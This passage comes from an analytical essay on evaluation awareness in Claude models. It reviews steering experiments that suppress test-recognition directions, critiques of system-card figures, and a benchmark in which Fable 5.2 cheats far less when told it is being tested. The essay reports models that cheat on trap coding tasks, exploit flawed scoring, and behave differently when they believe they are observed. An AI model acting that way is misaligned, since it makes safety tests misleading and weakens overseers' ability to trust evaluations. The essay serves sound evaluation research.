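Suppressing several of the directions changed the model's behaviour on the traps, while none of the ten random features had an effect. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends partly on something those directions carry. Evaluation awareness is the most natural interpretation, although the directions may also carry a sense of wrongdoing that accounts for the effect.

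Some evidence also suggests that part of the improvement came from something other than test recognition. One piece is the gap in research sabotage. Another is that the features that shrank most during training included one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and one for attempts to make a model act as a misaligned AI. Anthropic reads this as a sign of a real gain in alignment. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the model also improved on tests it could not have distinguished from real use. His argument is similar to comparing two models with test recognition fixed at zero. It is persuasive if those tests do look ordinary to the model and the improvement on them carries over to the more extreme scenarios.

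The most useful comparison may be between the final Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier snapshot from its training. When the researchers repeated the suppression on the earlier snapshot, remarks about testing fell to zero for almost every direction. Misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, and on the traps they sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. The final model thus behaved better when awareness was suppressed in both snapshots, which suggests that later training improved its behaviour other than through awareness. This comparison is closer to a controlled direct effect than the one with Sonnet 4, because the snapshots share most of their training and the researchers steered both. However, the steering did not bring awareness to the same level in both. The final model still mentioned tests more often, so some remaining awareness may have restrained it.

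The size of the effect probably doesn't generalize to other settings, because the traps closely resembled scenarios used in the model's training and suppression had no effect on the financial-crimes test. A developer deciding whether to release the model could still use the 8–9% figure without comparing it to any other model. If the suppression had no side effects, the figure is a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave on such traps if it were less likely to think they were tests.

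### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic changed its training for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Tim Hua, first author on the type-hints experiment, the model card states that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts resembling traps and that Opus 4.5's did not. The new training included chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Suppressing its awareness of being tested reduced these remarks but hardly affected its rate of misaligned actions.

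If the suppression worked, the two models had similar levels of stated awareness but depended on it to different degrees. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. In the causal graph, the change in training would then have weakened the arrows out of Z without reducing Z.

Hua also cautions that Anthropic steered only the middle layer and did not eliminate the remarks, so unstated awareness may have survived. Hua suggests steering several layers until the remarks disappear. Another forum user objected that this might suppress other traits, such as the model's willingness to say controversial things, without removing the influence of awareness.

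In April 2026, Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview at every layer. The researchers used three directions, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They used the same strength for all three, roughly the highest that kept unusual or garbled outputs negligible. The random controls came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

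This experiment is better than the one on Sonnet 4.5 because the rule for choosing the steering strength depends less on the result. But the researchers used an early version of the model, and they again compared the steered model with earlier models they hadn't steered. Even under suppression, the steered model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same researchers measured unstated evaluation awareness with a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, though its descriptions can contain invented details. After they removed audits that openly mentioned evaluation, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, usually unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, only seven (roughly 0.3%) showed any. This supports comparing models at near-zero awareness when predicting how they will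 act in ordinary use, although Anthropic notes that awareness could be more common in real settings with higher stakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports a significant rise in stated evaluation awareness over earlier models. The model's internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic calls the effects on behaviour so far modest, but considers the trend worth watching. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

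Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes results from the model's system card. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

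Cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Cheema also calls the prevalence figures unclear because the wording is confusing and the disclosure is incomplete. No reply from Anthropic appears under the post.

The criticism about size and direction is sound, because a choice shaped by awareness might be a refusal, a harmful action or a harmless change in approach. If the model took a misaligned action in 2% of transcripts, and the judge identified every case in which awareness mattered, the rate without awareness could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. The judge also inferred influence from transcripts and internal signals, not by changing the model's awareness and observing the result. The rise from 35% to 43% is therefore evidence that the update strengthened test recognition, or at least its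 apparent influence, but it doesn't show how much of any improvement in behaviour came through that channel.

High awareness would matter much less if behaviour did not depend on it. Cheema points out that Anthropic, in its document describing Claude's intended character, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A suppression experiment with random controls, run on both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, would be a more direct test of whether behaviour depends on awareness than the 43% figure is.

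### One line about a benchmark

A small experiment published in the same week suggests that the dependence can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a coding environment built as a trap, where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The results are also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

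| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |
| Effect of the update | 23 points | 46 points | |

Other tests also suggested that Fable 5.2's honesty depended on the setting. It cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's benchmark of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next-best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The comparison with Fable 5.1 uses one environment, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. After a comment from Hua, peralice dropped the post's original title, which called the model very paranoid.

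The wording of the line may matter as much as its mention of a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective of the test substantially improved its performance and naming a wrong one substantially worsened it. Peralice's line also gives a vague objective, since it states that the benchmark measures behaviour, so part of its effect on Fable 5.2 may come from hinting at what the evaluators want. Hsu and Arnesen's results also show that awareness can make test scores look worse than real behaviour, so both the direction and the size of the effect need to be measured.

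With Peralice's numbers, the share of a training effect attributed to test recognition depends on which model is the reference. Suppose a round of safety training turned a model like Fable 5.1 into one like Fable 5.2 and also raised test recognition by as much as the added line does. Cheating would fall from 57% to 7%, a drop of 50 points. Adding the extra recognition to the old model would lower cheating by 4 points, or 8% of the drop. Removing it from the new model would raise cheating by 27 points, or 54% of the drop. Both answers are correct, and the 23-point difference is the interaction between test recognition and the training's other effects.

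Suppressing awareness in Sonnet 4.5 gives the second kind of answer, because it removes recognition from the new model. Making Sonnet 4 more aware could have given a very different answer. Newer models may not always depend more on awareness. Fable 5.2 responded to the added line much more than its predecessor did, but the final version of Sonnet 4.5 was less sensitive to suppression than the earlier snapshot.

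Fable 5.2 may recognise the trap without help, so the 34% is not its rate of cheating when unaware of a test either. Suppose it recognises the trap unaided in a share r of runs, always recognises it when the line is present, and responds to its own recognition as it does to the line. Its rate of cheating when unaware is then (34 − 7r)/(1 − r) percent. If r were 43%, the share of audits in which awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices, this rate would be 54%. The same calculation for Fable 5.1, using Mythos 5.1's share of 35%, gives 59%. On runs where neither model recognised the trap, the update would then have reduced cheating by about 5 points, not 23.

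These figures are only an illustration, because audit scores are a poor guide to recognition in this environment. They are also very sensitive to r. For Fable 5.2, the rate of cheating when unaware would be 41% if r were 20%, and 75% if r were 60%. To find out whether the update made the model more honest, developers would have to measure how often each version recognises the trap in the runs without the line.
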